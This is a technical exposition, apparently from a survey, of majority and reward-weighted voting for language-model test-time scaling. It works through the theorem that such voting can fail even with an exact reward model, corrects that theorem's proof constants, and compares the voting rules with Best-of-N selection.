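Dividing by the product of (1 − xᵢ)/(K − 1) over all voters doesn't affect which answer comes out ahead, because that product is the same for every a. The factors for voters who chose something else cancel. Each voter who chose a contributes (K − 1)xᵢ/(1 − xᵢ), and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The most probable answer is therefore the winner of a weighted vote with weights

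wᵢ = ln[(K − 1) × xᵢ/(1 − xᵢ)].

Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Beyond Majority Voting* that no other rule with the same information has a higher expected accuracy. With two possible answers, a voter's weight is the logarithm of their odds of being right. A voter who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41, so the better voter outweighs five weaker voters but not six. With four possible answers, three weaker voters are enough to outweigh the better one, because independent voters are less likely to agree on a wrong answer by chance.

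A voter who performs exactly at chance, with xᵢ = 1/K, has a weight of zero. A voter who performs worse than chance has a negative weight, so their vote counts against the answer they choose.

### Why low scores should count against an answer

Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, apply the same reasoning to repeated samples from one model. For a solution with reward score p, they derive the weight

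w = ln[P(p | correct) / P(p | incorrect)] + ln[q(m − 1)/(1 − q)],

where q is the base model's success rate on the question and m is the number of different answers. The first term measures how much more often correct solutions get the score p than incorrect ones do. By Bayes' theorem, the two terms together are the log-odds formula with xᵢ replaced by the probability that this solution is correct given its score. The weight is negative when that probability is below 1/m.

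For a question with five answers and a success rate of 0.3, the second term is ln(0.3 × 4/0.7) = 0.54. If a solution's score is four times as common among correct solutions as among incorrect ones, its weight is 1.39 + 0.54 = 1.93. If the score is four times as common among incorrect solutions, the weight is −1.39 + 0.54 = −0.85, so ten such solutions make their answer less credible than a single one does. With raw scores as weights, even low-scoring solutions add to their answer's total, and ten solutions that each score 0.1 outweigh one that scores 0.9.

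With negative weights, the correct answer can win without passing the ratio test. If its average weight is positive and a rival's is negative, it beats that rival in the limit, no matter how often the rival appears.

In practice, q and the two score distributions are unknown. Kuang and colleagues got their best results from simpler functions with a single constant b, such as p − b or logit(p) − logit(b), where logit(p) = ln[p/(1 − p)]. They chose b to maximise accuracy on a set of labelled questions. The best value was above zero for every language model they examined, so a solution that scores below b counts against its answer.

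Subtracting a constant also increases the ratios between the weights that remain positive. On the invented question, 18 scored 0.8 and the wrong answer, 20, scored 0.4, but 20 won. Subtracting b = 0.3 reduces the weights to 0.5 and 0.1, which raises their ratio from 2 to 5, and 18 wins with a weighted vote of 0.05 to 0.03.

Kuang and colleagues tested 35 combinations of language models and process reward models. On average, logit weights matched the accuracy of raw-score weights with 37.1% of the computation on MATH and 21.3% on MATH-500. The benefit depends strongly on the reward model, as these accuracies on MATH show. They are averages over five language models with 32 samples per question:

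| Reward model | Plain vote | Raw scores | Logit weights | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-PRM800K-7B | 57.1% | 57.4% | 57.6% | 61.7% |
| Llama3.1-Mistral-8B | 57.1% | 59.4% | 62.6% | 65.3% |
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 57.1% | 60.8% | 63.3% | 66.5% |

The upper bound uses the full formula, with its terms estimated from the correct answers to the test questions. For some pairs of language model and reward model, weighted voting did worse than a plain vote. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, the Llama3.1-DS-8B reward model and 112 samples on MATH-500, a plain vote reached 61.3% accuracy, compared with 59.3% when votes were weighted by raw scores and 60.1% with logit weights.

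Part of the gap to the upper bound comes from using one weighting function for all questions. The best function varied widely from question to question, and Kuang and colleagues tried to predict it but failed. Their estimates of q were also poor, with an average error above 0.2 for most reward models.

Even with the true q, the formula counts agreement on a common error as evidence that the answer is right, because it assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely. The invented question has 14 possible answers, and the wrong answer 20 is six times as likely as any other wrong answer. If the scores carry no information, every vote has the weight ln(0.1 × 13/0.9) = 0.37, and 20 wins as it does in a plain vote.

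### When a plain count is the best rule

If all voters are equally accurate, the log-odds formula gives them equal weights. If they also do better than chance, the weights are positive and the rule picks the answer with the most votes. Ai and colleagues conclude that majority voting is Bayes-optimal for identical voters, meaning no other rule based on the same votes is right more often on average. They apply this to repeated samples from one model, which are identical voters by construction.

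The optimality result is consistent with the theorem of Di and colleagues that voting can keep a constant error with unlimited samples, because its assumptions exclude the questions on which voting fails. If every sample is right with the same probability x > 1/K and the errors are spread evenly, each wrong answer has probability (1 − x)/(K − 1), which is less than x. The correct answer is therefore the most likely one on every question, and a plain vote converges to perfect accuracy.

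Ai and colleagues spread errors evenly by randomly shuffling the labels of the answer options. Over many shuffles, a model's errors fall equally on A, B, C and D. But on any one question, shuffling only changes the letter attached to the model's most likely wrong answer, which will keep appearing in repeated samples. Their justification also assumes that a model is equally accurate on all questions, which they concede may not hold. In an appendix they allow difficulty to vary, but their formula still makes the correct answer more likely than any single wrong one, even on the hardest question.

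Without these assumptions, a plain count can be far from optimal even for identical voters. Suppose every question has two possible answers, and each sample is right with probability 0.9 on half of the questions and 0.3 on the other half. Average accuracy is 60%, so the formula reduces to a plain count, whose accuracy converges to 50% as samples are added. With enough samples, someone who knew the two success rates could do much better by returning the leading answer when the split is about 90 to 10 and the runner-up when it is about 70 to 30, since the leader is wrong in that case. The samples are independent once the question is fixed, but not when the question is drawn at random, because if one sample is wrong, the question is probably hard and the next sample is likely to be wrong too.

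Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, calculate what such shared difficulty costs in a model of yes-or-no questions. Every voter has the same accuracy α > 1/2, and a hidden, normally distributed factor makes their errors correlate with strength ρ > 0. When the factor is unfavourable enough, more than half of all voters are wrong, however many there are. Even for the best possible rule, the error rate with unlimited voters converges to

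Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/√ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For voters who are right 80% of the time, this comes to 3% if ρ = 0.2 and nearly 12% if ρ = 0.5. With independent errors it would be zero.

The Bayes-optimality theorem concerns average accuracy over a population of questions, and it compares voting only with other rules that use the same votes. Di and colleagues' theorem concerns the worst case and also covers votes weighted with an exact reward function.

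## A hard instance for voting, built step by step

To prove that voting can fail even with an exact reward function, Di and colleagues construct a question on which the correct answer has the best score but too few votes. They use the weighted vote described above, except that it submits the k answers with the largest totals, or every distinct answer if the samples contain k or fewer.

### The statement

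Theorem 4.1 of the paper, which appeared in October 2025 and then at the ICLR 2026 conference, applies to any increasing weight function w. It also applies to the plain vote, where all weights are equal. Suppose that

C* ≥ 1 + 2k·w(1)/w(1/2).

Then there is an instance with coverage coefficient C* and an exact reward model (r̂ = r*) on which, for every N ≥ 9C*·log(2k + 2),

regret = Ω(1).

The logarithm is natural. Ω(1) means that the regret stays above some fixed positive number, which is 1/4 in the proof. So if the correct answer is rare enough, there is a question on which voting loses at least a quarter of the available reward, no matter how many samples it counts and even though the reward model makes no mistakes.

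The instance depends on w, k and C*, so a different weight function may need a different question. It does not depend on N, so voting fails on the same question with a thousand samples or a billion. This is why voting is not scaling-monotonic.

The condition on C* limits how probable the correct answer can be. For a plain vote with one submission, the condition is C* ≥ 3, so the correct answer has a probability of at most 1/3. With w(r) = r, a score of 1 counts twice as much as a score of 1/2, so the condition becomes C* ≥ 5 and the maximum probability falls to 1/5.

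For the plain vote with one submission, the theorem adds little, because convergence to the mode already implies that the vote fails on any question whose mode is wrong. The theorem's new result is that weighting the votes with a perfect reward model does not prevent this failure, and neither does allowing several submissions.

### The parts of the instance

Write η = 2w(1)/w(1/2). The instance has k + 2 possible answers:

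| Answer | How many | True reward | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, y* | 1 | 1 | 1/C* |
| Rivals, y₁ to y_k | k | 1/2 | η/C* |
| Filler, y₀ | 1 | 0 | 1 − (1 + ηk)/C* |

For example, the task could be to write a program, with the reward being the share of tests it passes. The correct program passes all of them, the rivals pass half, and the filler passes none. The test suite is then an exact reward model. Voting would submit a program that fails half the tests, even though one of the sampled programs passes every test and earns the full reward.

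The choice of C* fixes the probability of the correct answer. Its weight, w(1), is the largest of all, so the rivals have to make up for their lower weight with more votes. The rivals win by the ratio test for weighted votes, because each is η times as frequent as the correct answer, whose weight is larger by a factor of only η/2. In the limit, each rival therefore has the total

w(1/2) × η/C* = 2w(1)/C*,

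which is exactly twice the correct answer's total of w(1)/C*.

The factor of 2 in the definition of η allows for random variation in the counts. Any factor above 1 would put the rivals ahead in the limit, but with a factor close to 1, the vote takes more samples to settle. For example, with k = 1, w(r) = r and C* = 10, a factor of 1.1 gives the rival probability 0.22, and the limiting totals are 0.11 for the rival and 0.10 for the correct answer. The correct answer still wins about 21% of the time after 1,000 samples and 0.6% after 10,000. With a factor of 2, it wins less than once in ten billion runs of 1,000 samples.

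The larger factor makes the rivals use up more probability, so the condition on C* is stricter than it has to be. For C* = 20 and w(r) = r, the theorem covers at most four submissions. But nine rivals with probability 0.105 each would have limiting totals of 0.0525, compared with 0.05 for the correct answer, so a rule with nine submissions would eventually fail too.

The instance needs k rivals because the rule submits k answers. If there were only k − 1 rivals and the filler had zero weight, the correct answer would rank k-th at worst, so the rule would submit it and the regret would be zero. The need for k rivals also clarifies a remark by Di and colleagues that submitting more answers does not guarantee consistent improvement. On any one question, a larger k cannot hurt, because the top k + 1 answers include the top k. The theorem holds for many values of k because each value has its own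 instance, with one more rival each time k increases by one.

The filler gets the remaining probability, which is not negative because C* ≥ 1 + ηk, and is zero when the two sides are equal. For a plain vote with k = 1 and C* = 3, the question therefore has only two possible answers, and the base model gives the wrong one with probability 2/3. For larger values of C*, the filler lets the correct answer become rarer without changing the ratio of its probability to each rival's.

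### One submission

With k = 1, w(r) = r and C* = 10, the weight ratio w(1)/w(1/2) is 2 and η is 4. The limiting totals are:

| Answer | Reward | Probability | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Rival | 1/2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Correct answer | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A plain vote over many samples would return the worthless filler, with a regret of 1. Weighting the votes by the exact reward eliminates the filler but selects a mediocre answer, which only cuts the regret to 1/2. Best-of-N would return the correct answer as soon as it appeared among the samples.

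In a typical run of ten samples, the filler appears five times, the rival four times and the correct answer once. The weighted totals are 0, 2 and 1, so the rival wins. The correct answer wins only if it gets more than half as many votes as the rival, which happens fairly often with so few samples. If ties are broken at random, the rule returns the correct answer 23% of the time, compared with 10% for a single sample. With 100 samples, it returns the correct answer only 1.4% of the time.

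The expected regret falls at first and then rises as the number of samples grows. With a single sample, which is often the filler, it is 0.70. It is 0.39 with ten samples, 0.49 with a hundred and 0.50 with a thousand.

### Three submissions

Let the rule submit three answers, keep w(r) = r, and set C* = 20. The correct answer has probability 0.05, each of the three rivals has 0.20, and the filler has the remaining 0.35. In the limit, the weighted totals are 0.05 for the correct answer, 0.10 for each rival and 0 for the filler. The correct answer comes fourth, so the rule does not submit it.

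| Samples | Chance that the correct answer is among the samples | Chance that the rule submits it | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 39% | 0.31 |
| 100 | 99% | 13% | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | under 0.002% | 0.50 |

With ten samples, the rule fails mainly because the correct answer often doesn't appear. When it does appear, the rule nearly always submits it. One vote for the correct answer counts as much as two votes for a rival, so the rule leaves the correct answer out only if all three rivals get at least two votes each, which rarely happens with ten samples.

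With 100 samples, the correct answer almost always appears, about five times on average, but each rival appears about 20 times. The correct answer's five votes at full weight total 5, while a rival's 20 votes at half weight total 10. But the counts vary enough that the correct answer overtakes at least one rival in about one run in eight. For instance, if it appears nine times and one of the rivals only 16 times, it beats that rival 9 to 8 and takes its place.

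Each rival's expected lead over the correct answer grows in proportion to N, while the lead's standard deviation grows only in proportion to √N. The lead is the rival's votes minus twice the correct answer's votes. At N = 100 it averages 10, with a standard deviation of about 6. At N = 1,000 it averages 100, with a standard deviation of about 20, so all three rivals are very likely to still be ahead.

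As the number of samples grows from ten to a thousand, the chance that they include the correct answer rises from 40% to nearly 100%, while the chance that voting selects it falls from 39% to almost zero. The main cause of error therefore changes from the correct answer being absent to its being unchosen.

### The proof

The proof has to cover every allowed combination of w, k and C*, so it works with general counts. Let N* be the number of times the correct answer appears among the N samples, and Nᵢ the number of times rival i appears. On average, N* is N/C* and each Nᵢ is ηN/C*.

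Call a run typical if N* is less than 3/2 of its average and every Nᵢ is more than 3/4 of its average. In a typical run, each rival's weighted count satisfies

w(1/2)·Nᵢ > w(1/2) × (3/4)·ηN/C* = (3/2)·w(1)·N/C* > w(1)·N*.

The middle equality holds because w(1/2)·η = 2w(1) by the definition of η. The proof needs the full factor of 2 so that the rival still comes out ahead when it falls a quarter below its average and the correct answer exceeds its own average by half, since 3/4 divided by 3/2 is 1/2.

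In a typical run, all k rivals therefore outrank the correct answer and keep it out of the top k. The provision for samples with few distinct answers doesn't change this. Every rival has appeared at least once, so if the correct answer has appeared too, there are more than k distinct answers and the provision doesn't apply.

The published proof has a small gap here. Di and colleagues conclude that the rule submits exactly the k rivals, but it may also submit the filler. In a plain vote on the three-submission example, the filler is the most common answer, so the rule submits it with two of the rivals. The filler only replaces a rival, so the correct answer is still not submitted and the best submitted answer still has a reward of at most 1/2. If k = 1 and the filler takes the only place, the reward is 0. In either case, a typical run has a regret of at least 1/2.

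We still need to show that most runs are typical. A run is atypical if the correct answer appears too often or if any of the k rivals appears too rarely. These k + 1 events are not independent, because a sample that gives one answer cannot also give another. We can still use the union bound, which states that the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, whether or not the events are independent.

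For the separate probabilities, Di and colleagues use Chernoff bounds, which limit how far a count of independent successes is likely to stray from its average. They bound the probability that the correct answer appears too often by e^(−N/(9C*)), and the probability that a given rival appears too rarely by e^(−ηN/(4C*)). Since η is greater than 1, the second bound is smaller than the first, and the sum over all k + 1 events is at most

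(k + 1)·e^(−N/(9C*)).

When N = 9C*·log(2k + 2), the exponential equals 1/(2k + 2), so the sum is 1/2. For this and every larger N, at least half the runs are typical. Each typical run has regret at least 1/2, and no run has negative regret, so the expected regret is at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. As N grows, the share of typical runs approaches 1 and the lower bound on expected regret rises to 1/2.

Once there are enough samples for the theorem to apply, they almost certainly include the correct answer. At the threshold, it appears 9·log(2k + 2) times on average, which is more than 12 even for k = 1. The probability that it never appears is at most (2k + 2)⁻⁹, or less than 4 in a million.

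The threshold grows only in proportion to C* because these bounds measure deviations relative to the average count. Hoeffding's inequality, which measures them in absolute terms, would bound the chance that the correct answer appears too often by e^(−N/(2C*²)), so the required number of samples would grow with the square of C*. For C* = 100, the exponent would be −N/20,000 instead of −N/900.

### Checking the constants

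The printed bound on the rivals' counts is too strong to be true. In the example with one submission and 100 samples, the rival appears 40 times on average. The bound puts the probability of 30 or fewer appearances at no more than e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000, but the actual probability is about 1 in 40.

The standard forms of the Chernoff bound are in Mulzer (2018), in *Five Proofs of Chernoff's Bound with Applications*. For a count X with average μ, and a relative deviation δ between 0 and 1,

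P(X ≤ (1 − δ)μ) ≤ e^(−δ²μ/2) and P(X ≥ (1 + δ)μ) ≤ e^(−δ²μ/4).

For a rival, δ = 1/4 and μ = ηN/C*, so the correct exponent is ηN/(32C*), one eighth of the printed exponent. In the example with 100 samples, the corrected bound is 29%, which is loose but valid.

For the correct answer, δ = 1/2 and μ = N/C*, so the exponent is N/(16C*) instead of the printed N/(9C*). The printed bound is only slightly off here, since a sharper form of the inequality in Mulzer gives about N/(9.24C*). It holds for small C*, but once C* exceeds 44, the true probability decays more slowly than e^(−N/(9C*)), so the printed bound fails for large enough N.

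Because w never decreases, w(1) is at least w(1/2), and η is at least 2. The exponent for the rivals, ηN/(32C*), is therefore at least N/(16C*), which is the exponent for the correct answer. The probability that a run is not typical is then at most

(k + 1)·e^(−N/(16C*)),

and the rest of the proof goes through unchanged with 16 in place of 9. The regret is at least 1/4 whenever N ≥ 16C*·log(2k + 2). For the two examples, this changes the number of samples needed as follows:

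| Example | Printed threshold | Threshold from the standard bounds |
|---|---|---|
| k = 1, C* = 10 | 125 | 222 |
| k = 3, C* = 20 | 375 | 666 |

*Probabilistic Tools for the Analysis of Randomized Optimization Heuristics* (2018) gives a better constant of 1/3 instead of 1/4 for counts that are too high, which improves the exponent for the correct answer to N/(12C*). But this doesn't lower the threshold for every weight function, because in a plain vote η is exactly 2, so the exponent for the rivals stays at N/(16C*).

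For the three-submission example at N = 1,000, the standard bounds give at most a 4.4% chance that the correct answer appears too often and at most a 0.6% chance that at least one of the three rivals appears too rarely. At least 95% of runs are therefore typical, so the regret is at least 0.475, which is already close to the true value of 0.50.

The printed threshold turns out to be sufficient after all, but proving it takes a different argument. The published proof bounds each count separately, which is wasteful, because a rival can have an unusually low count and still beat the correct answer. It is more efficient to bound the difference between the two weighted totals, as in the earlier proof for the plain vote. Let each sample add w(1/2) to a running sum if it gives the rival, subtract w(1) if it gives the correct answer, and change nothing otherwise. The rival fails to outrank the correct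 answer only if the sum ends at zero or below. Applying Markov's inequality to an exponential of this sum, and choosing the best exponent, bounds the probability of that event by

(1 − g/C*)^N, where g = 1 + 2ρ − (1 + ρ)·2^(ρ/(1+ρ)) and ρ = w(1)/w(1/2).

The value of g increases with ρ, so it is smallest for the plain vote, where ρ = 1 and g = 3 − 2√2, or about 0.17. This agrees with the earlier formula for two answers with probabilities p and q, because (√p − √q)² equals (3 − 2√2)/C* when p = 2/C* and q = 1/C*. For w(r) = r, g is about 0.24.

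By a union bound over the k rivals, the probability that at least one fails to outrank the correct answer is at most k·e^(−0.17N/C*) for any weight function. At the printed threshold of 9C*·log(2k + 2) samples, this bound is at most 13% for every k. The regret is then at least 0.43, above the 1/4 needed for the theorem.

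## Which assumptions the failure needs

In the instance that defeats weighted voting, wrong answers receive half the maximum reward, the weight function is fixed in advance, and every sample that reaches the one correct answer adds to the same total. Changing these features one at a time shows which ones the failure needs and which only simplify the proof. Di and colleagues do not make the calculations below, which all start from the limit of the weighted vote, where the answer with the largest product of probability and weight wins.

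### Right-or-wrong rewards

Di and colleagues note that mathematics problems with a unique correct answer have rewards of only 0 or 1, but their hard instance gives partial credit. Suppose an exact checker supplies right-or-wrong rewards and w(0) = 0, as with w(r) = r. Wrong answers then have a total of zero however often they occur, so a single correct sample wins the vote. The regret is the probability that no sample is correct,

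(1 − 1/C*)^N,

which goes to zero as N grows.

*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) suggests how much such a checker would help. For three models on 150 questions, with 16 samples each, the majority vote was right 78.4% of the time and the correct answer was among the samples 87.7% of the time. An exact checker would have corrected 43% of the failed votes, but in the other 57% none of the samples was correct.

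The failure returns if wrong answers carry some weight. Let w(0) be positive, give the correct answer probability 1/C*, and split the rest evenly among k wrong answers with reward 0. In the limit, all k outrank the correct answer if

w(0) × (1 − 1/C*)/k > w(1)/C*, or equivalently C* > 1 + k·w(1)/w(0).

The regret then tends to 1, because every answer the rule submits earns zero reward. Exponential weights, w(r) = e^(βr), can have this problem because w(0) is 1. With β = 2 and C* = 10, a wrong answer with probability 0.9 has a total weight of 0.9, while the correct answer has 0.1 × e² = 0.74. With β = 3, the correct answer's total rises to 2.0 and it wins.

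Score errors can also give wrong answers some weight, but with w(r) = r, small errors are harmless on right-or-wrong questions. With exact scores, the correct answer's limiting total would be 1/C* and all the others would be zero. Errors can lower the first total and raise the others, and these changes add up to the average absolute error of the scores. That average is at most ε_RM, the square root of the mean squared error. The correct answer therefore beats all wrong answers combined by at least

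g = 1/C* − ε_RM.

If g is positive, Hoeffding's inequality implies that the correct answer loses with probability at most e^(−Ng²/2), whatever the question's other properties. So on right-or-wrong questions, weighted voting with w(r) = r is scaling-monotonic. The theorem's conclusion about weighted voting does not apply to the mathematics problems in Di and colleagues' experiments, at least for this weight function and a sufficiently accurate reward model.

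"Sufficiently accurate" is a strict condition, though. For C* = 10, ε_RM has to be below 0.1. This threshold can't be relaxed, because answers can tie when ε_RM is exactly 0.1. This happens if the correct answer has probability 0.1 and a score of 0.9, and a single wrong answer has probability 0.9 and a score of 0.1. In the earlier example where the wrong answer 20 had a score of 0.5, ε_RM was 0.27, and 20 won by 0.15 to 0.10.

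Errors are most harmful when they favour common answers. Bay and Yearick note that Best-of-N with a "frequency-like scorer" does no better than returning the mode. Weighted voting with such a scorer does no better either, because the most frequent answer also has the largest weight.

### The largest regret with exact scores

With partial credit, weighted voting can fail even when every score is exact, and the weight function determines how badly. Let w be continuous and increasing, with w(1) > 0, and let C* be greater than k + 1. Over all questions with this C*, the largest regret in the limit of unlimited samples is the δ that solves

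w(1 − δ) = k·w(1)/(C* − 1),

or 1 if w(0) is already at least as large as the right-hand side.

To see that no question does worse, suppose the limiting regret on some question is d > 0. The rule then submits k answers with rewards of at most 1 − d, and each has a total at least as large as the correct answer's, which is w(1)/C*. Their weights are at most w(1 − d), so each must have a probability of at least w(1)/(C*·w(1 − d)). Together the k answers can have at most the probability that the correct answer leaves over, so

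k·w(1)/(C*·w(1 − d)) ≤ 1 − 1/C*.

Rearranging gives w(1 − d) ≥ k·w(1)/(C* − 1). Since w is increasing, d cannot be larger than δ.

For the other direction, pick any d slightly below δ. Create k rivals with reward 1 − d and split the probability 1 − 1/C* evenly among them. Now w(1 − d) is greater than k·w(1)/(C* − 1), so each rival's total satisfies

w(1 − d) × (C* − 1)/(k·C*) > w(1)/C*.

All k rivals outrank the correct answer, and the regret tends to d. Some question therefore comes as close to δ as desired.

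For w(r) = r, the formula gives δ = 1 − k/(C* − 1), which is 8/9 for k = 1 and C* = 10. The published instance has a limiting regret of only 1/2 because it fixes the rivals' reward at 1/2. A rival with probability 0.9 and reward 0.12 beats the correct answer by 0.108 to 0.100, which raises the limiting regret to 0.88. This vote converges slowly. The correct answer still wins 42% of the time with 100 samples, 21% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

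For exponential weights, dividing both sides of the equation by e^β gives e^(−βδ) = k/(C* − 1), so

δ = ln((C* − 1)/k)/β,

again with a maximum of 1. Steeper weights therefore shrink the worst case in proportion to 1/β. The linear weights r − b that Kuang and colleagues tested give (1 − b) times the value for w(r) = r, so b = 0.5 halves it.

| Weight function | Largest limiting regret (k = 1, C* = 10) |
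|---|---|
| Constant (plain vote) | 1 |
| e^(2r) | 1 |
| r | 0.89 |
| r² | 0.67 |
| r − 0.5 | 0.44 |
| e^(5r) | 0.44 |
| e^(20r) | 0.11 |

No continuous weight function can guarantee zero error. When a rival's reward is close enough to 1, its weight is almost w(1), the weight of the correct answer, so it needs only slightly more probability than the correct answer to win. For k = 1, a rival can have that much probability whenever the correct answer's probability is below one half.

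### The price of steep weights

The table seems to recommend the steepest possible weights, but it assumes exact scores. Suppose the correct answer has probability 0.1 and a score of 0.8, while a worthless answer with probability 0.001 has a score of 1.0. With exponential weights, the worthless answer wins in the limit if

0.001 × e^β > 0.1 × e^(0.8β).

This simplifies to e^(0.2β) > 100, or β > 5 × ln 100, which is about 23. Above that value, the weighted vote returns the rare wrong answer. If the remaining probability of 0.899 belongs to a single wrong answer with a score of 0, the vote returns that common wrong answer when β is below about 2.7.

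At β = 25, each sample of the rare answer counts as much as 148 samples of the correct answer:

| Samples | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote accuracy | 65% | 90% | 37% | 14% |

Accuracy rises while the correct answer is still missing from some runs, then falls as the rare answer starts to appear. The reward model in this example is fairly accurate by the usual measure (ε_RM = 0.07).

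A reward model could realistically give high scores to rare wrong answers. According to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), drawing more samples makes Best-of-N select more atypical responses, which lie outside the reward model's training data and get high scores through spurious correlations.

Variable scores can also make the vote pick a wrong answer if the program weights each solution separately. Nguyen and colleagues analyse scores that follow a normal distribution, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer. If the rule adds up the scores, this variation averages out. If it compares each answer's highest score, the answer with the largest σ wins in the limit, even if its mean is low. Exponential weights fall between these two rules, since an answer's average weight is e^(βμ + β²σ²/2) and the σ term grows faster with β. Suppose two answers are equally frequent, the correct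 one has μ = 2 and σ = 0.5, and the wrong one has μ = 1 and σ = 1. The wrong answer wins once β is above about 2.7.

Soft Best-of-N, a related rule, provides more direct evidence on steepness. It picks one sample at random with probability proportional to e^(β × score). An answer's total probability across its samples equals its share of the exponential vote, so the vote returns the answer that soft Best-of-N is most likely to pick. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove that, for a broad class of selection methods, the expected true reward either moves in one direction as selection gets more aggressive or reverses direction exactly once. When it rises and then falls, they call the turning point the hacking threshold. Their algorithm for finding this threshold needs examples with known true rewards.

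*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) also finds that an intermediate steepness works best, in a simplified mathematical model where the reward differs slightly from the true objective. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested soft Best-of-N on models that turn images and instructions into robot movements, with 75 candidates per decision. Moderate values of β did better than always taking the top-scoring candidate. Very soft selection lost most of the gain over no selection, and no single β was best for both task success and safety under every type of error.

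Developers of voting systems therefore tune the steepness. *VecCISC* (2026) weights votes by a critic model's scores and sets the softmax temperature (1/β) by grid search. When Taubenfeld and colleagues used the model's confidence directly as the weight, instead of tuned exponential weights, the saving in samples fell from 46% to 32%.

### The order of choices

The question on which voting fails in the theorem depends on the weight function, so a different weight function may well succeed on it. In the earlier one-submission example, the rival had probability 0.4 and reward 1/2. Cubing the rewards makes the correct answer win, because the rival's total falls to 0.05 while the correct answer's total stays at 0.10. But if the rival's probability rises to 0.9, it wins even with cubed rewards, by 0.1125 to 0.10.

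With exact scores, a developer who knew C* could keep the limiting regret below a target δ by setting β slightly above ln((C* − 1)/k)/δ, which is about 44 for C* = 10, k = 1 and δ = 0.05. An upper bound on C* would also work, because the worst case gets worse as C* grows. This choice of β still nearly works when the score errors are small. The errors can change an answer's limiting total by at most β·e^β·ε_RM, which is small compared with the correct answer's total of e^β/C* as long as ε_RM is far below 1/(βC*), or about 0.002 for these values. With the ε_RM of 0.07 in the example above, β = 44 returns the worthless answer.

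Given an accurate enough reward model, some weight function meets any given target. Weighted voting still isn't scaling-monotonic, because under that definition the rule must be chosen before the target. Increasing β along with N doesn't help either, since the rule then becomes Best-of-N, which has its own lower bound on regret.

C* is hard to know because it depends on the probability of the correct answer, and the developer doesn't know which answer that is. It also varies from question to question. With one submission and β = 5, the worst-case regret is 0.44 at C* = 10 but reaches 1 at about C* = 149, when the correct answer has a probability of 0.7%. The alternative to voting that Di and colleagues propose also has a setting that depends on C*.

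### One correct answer, reliably grouped

The theorem assumes that exactly one answer has the highest reward. A real program meets this assumption only if it recognises different forms of the same answer. When Yu and colleagues use a language model to count votes, they instruct it to treat 0.75, 3/4 and 75% as equal. Suppose a base model writes the correct answer in these three forms with probabilities 0.15, 0.20 and 0.10, and gives one wrong answer with probability 0.30. The correct answer wins a plain vote by 0.45 to 0.30 if the program counts the three forms together, but loses if it counts them separately.

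Errors in grouping answers can cause a failure that the formula above rules out. If the correct answer has probability 0.5, a weighted vote with one submission, exact scores and w(r) = r has no limiting regret. But if the correct answer is split into five forms with probability 0.1 each, a rival with the other 0.5 wins when its reward is above 0.2, so the regret can be almost 0.8. Right-or-wrong rewards also prevent this failure, because some form of the correct answer wins if wrong answers have no weight.

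Gui and colleagues prove that failing to group wrong answers can only help the correct one. Grouping too much is harmful because a group may then mix right and wrong outputs. If the program returns a random member of the winning group, its chance of being right is the share of correct outputs in that group, and more samples won't raise it.

C* is ambiguous when a question has several correct answers, because it compares an ideal policy's probabilities with the base model's, and more than one policy can be ideal. Suppose the base model gives each of five equally good answers probability 0.1. A policy that always gives the same one of the five has C* = 1/0.1 = 10, while a policy that chooses evenly among them has C* = 0.2/0.1 = 2. Both earn full reward. Di and colleagues leave the definition for multiple correct answers to future work.

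Open-ended outputs such as essays and long programs may never repeat. If all N samples are different, a plain count is an N-way tie, and breaking it at random is no better than taking a single sample. A weighted vote with any increasing weight function returns the sample with the highest score, so it is the same as Best-of-N. The convergence theorems of Wu and colleagues still hold in principle, but their error bound is useful only when N is large compared with 1/δ², where δ is now the gap between the two most probable answers. When every possible text has a tiny probability, δ is tiny too, and no realistic N is large enough.

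Developers therefore need some other way to decide which outputs agree. *PoTRE* (2026) uses exact string matching for structured answers. For free-form financial reasoning, it uses a language model to identify the most common answer by meaning. *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency* (Ontalvilla, Azkune and Ormazabal, 2026) converts each output into a vector that represents its meaning, clusters the vectors, and returns the output closest to the centre of the largest cluster. This raised accuracy by up to 4 points on programming problems and up to 17 on mathematics, compared with picking a sample at random. Asking a language model to pick the most consistent output often worked less well as the number of candidates grew.

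With clustering, the vote favours the most common kind of output, which helps only if outputs of the same kind tend to be right or wrong together. This may not hold for code, because two nearly identical programs can differ in one character that makes one of them fail.

Evaluations can hide this difficulty. Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, tested ensembles of different models on free-form questions and counted a vote as successful if more than half of the models were correct. This count requires knowing which answers are correct, so Kim calls it a diagnostic, "not a deployable vote over answer strings".

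## Selection rules that avoid the failure, and what they cost

A weighted vote multiplies frequency by reward, so a mediocre answer can win by being common. The simplest way to prevent this is to ignore frequency, as Best-of-N does.

### Best-of-N and overrated answers

In the one-submission instance, the worthless filler has probability 0.5, the rival (reward 1/2) has 0.4 and the correct answer has 0.1. With exact rewards, Best-of-N selects the correct answer if it appears at least once among the samples, which happens 65% of the time with ten samples and 99% with 44. With 100 samples, its expected regret is about 0.00001, compared with 0.49 for the weighted vote.

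Now suppose the reward model makes a rare mistake. Take 0.001 of the filler's probability and give it to another worthless answer, which the reward model scores at 1, while the correct answer gets 0.99. The reward model is still accurate on average (ε_RM = 0.03). The accuracy of Best-of-N peaks at 95% with about 44 samples, then falls to 37% with 1,000 and less than 0.01% with 10,000. With 10,000 samples, the overrated answer almost certainly appears at least once, which is enough for it to win.

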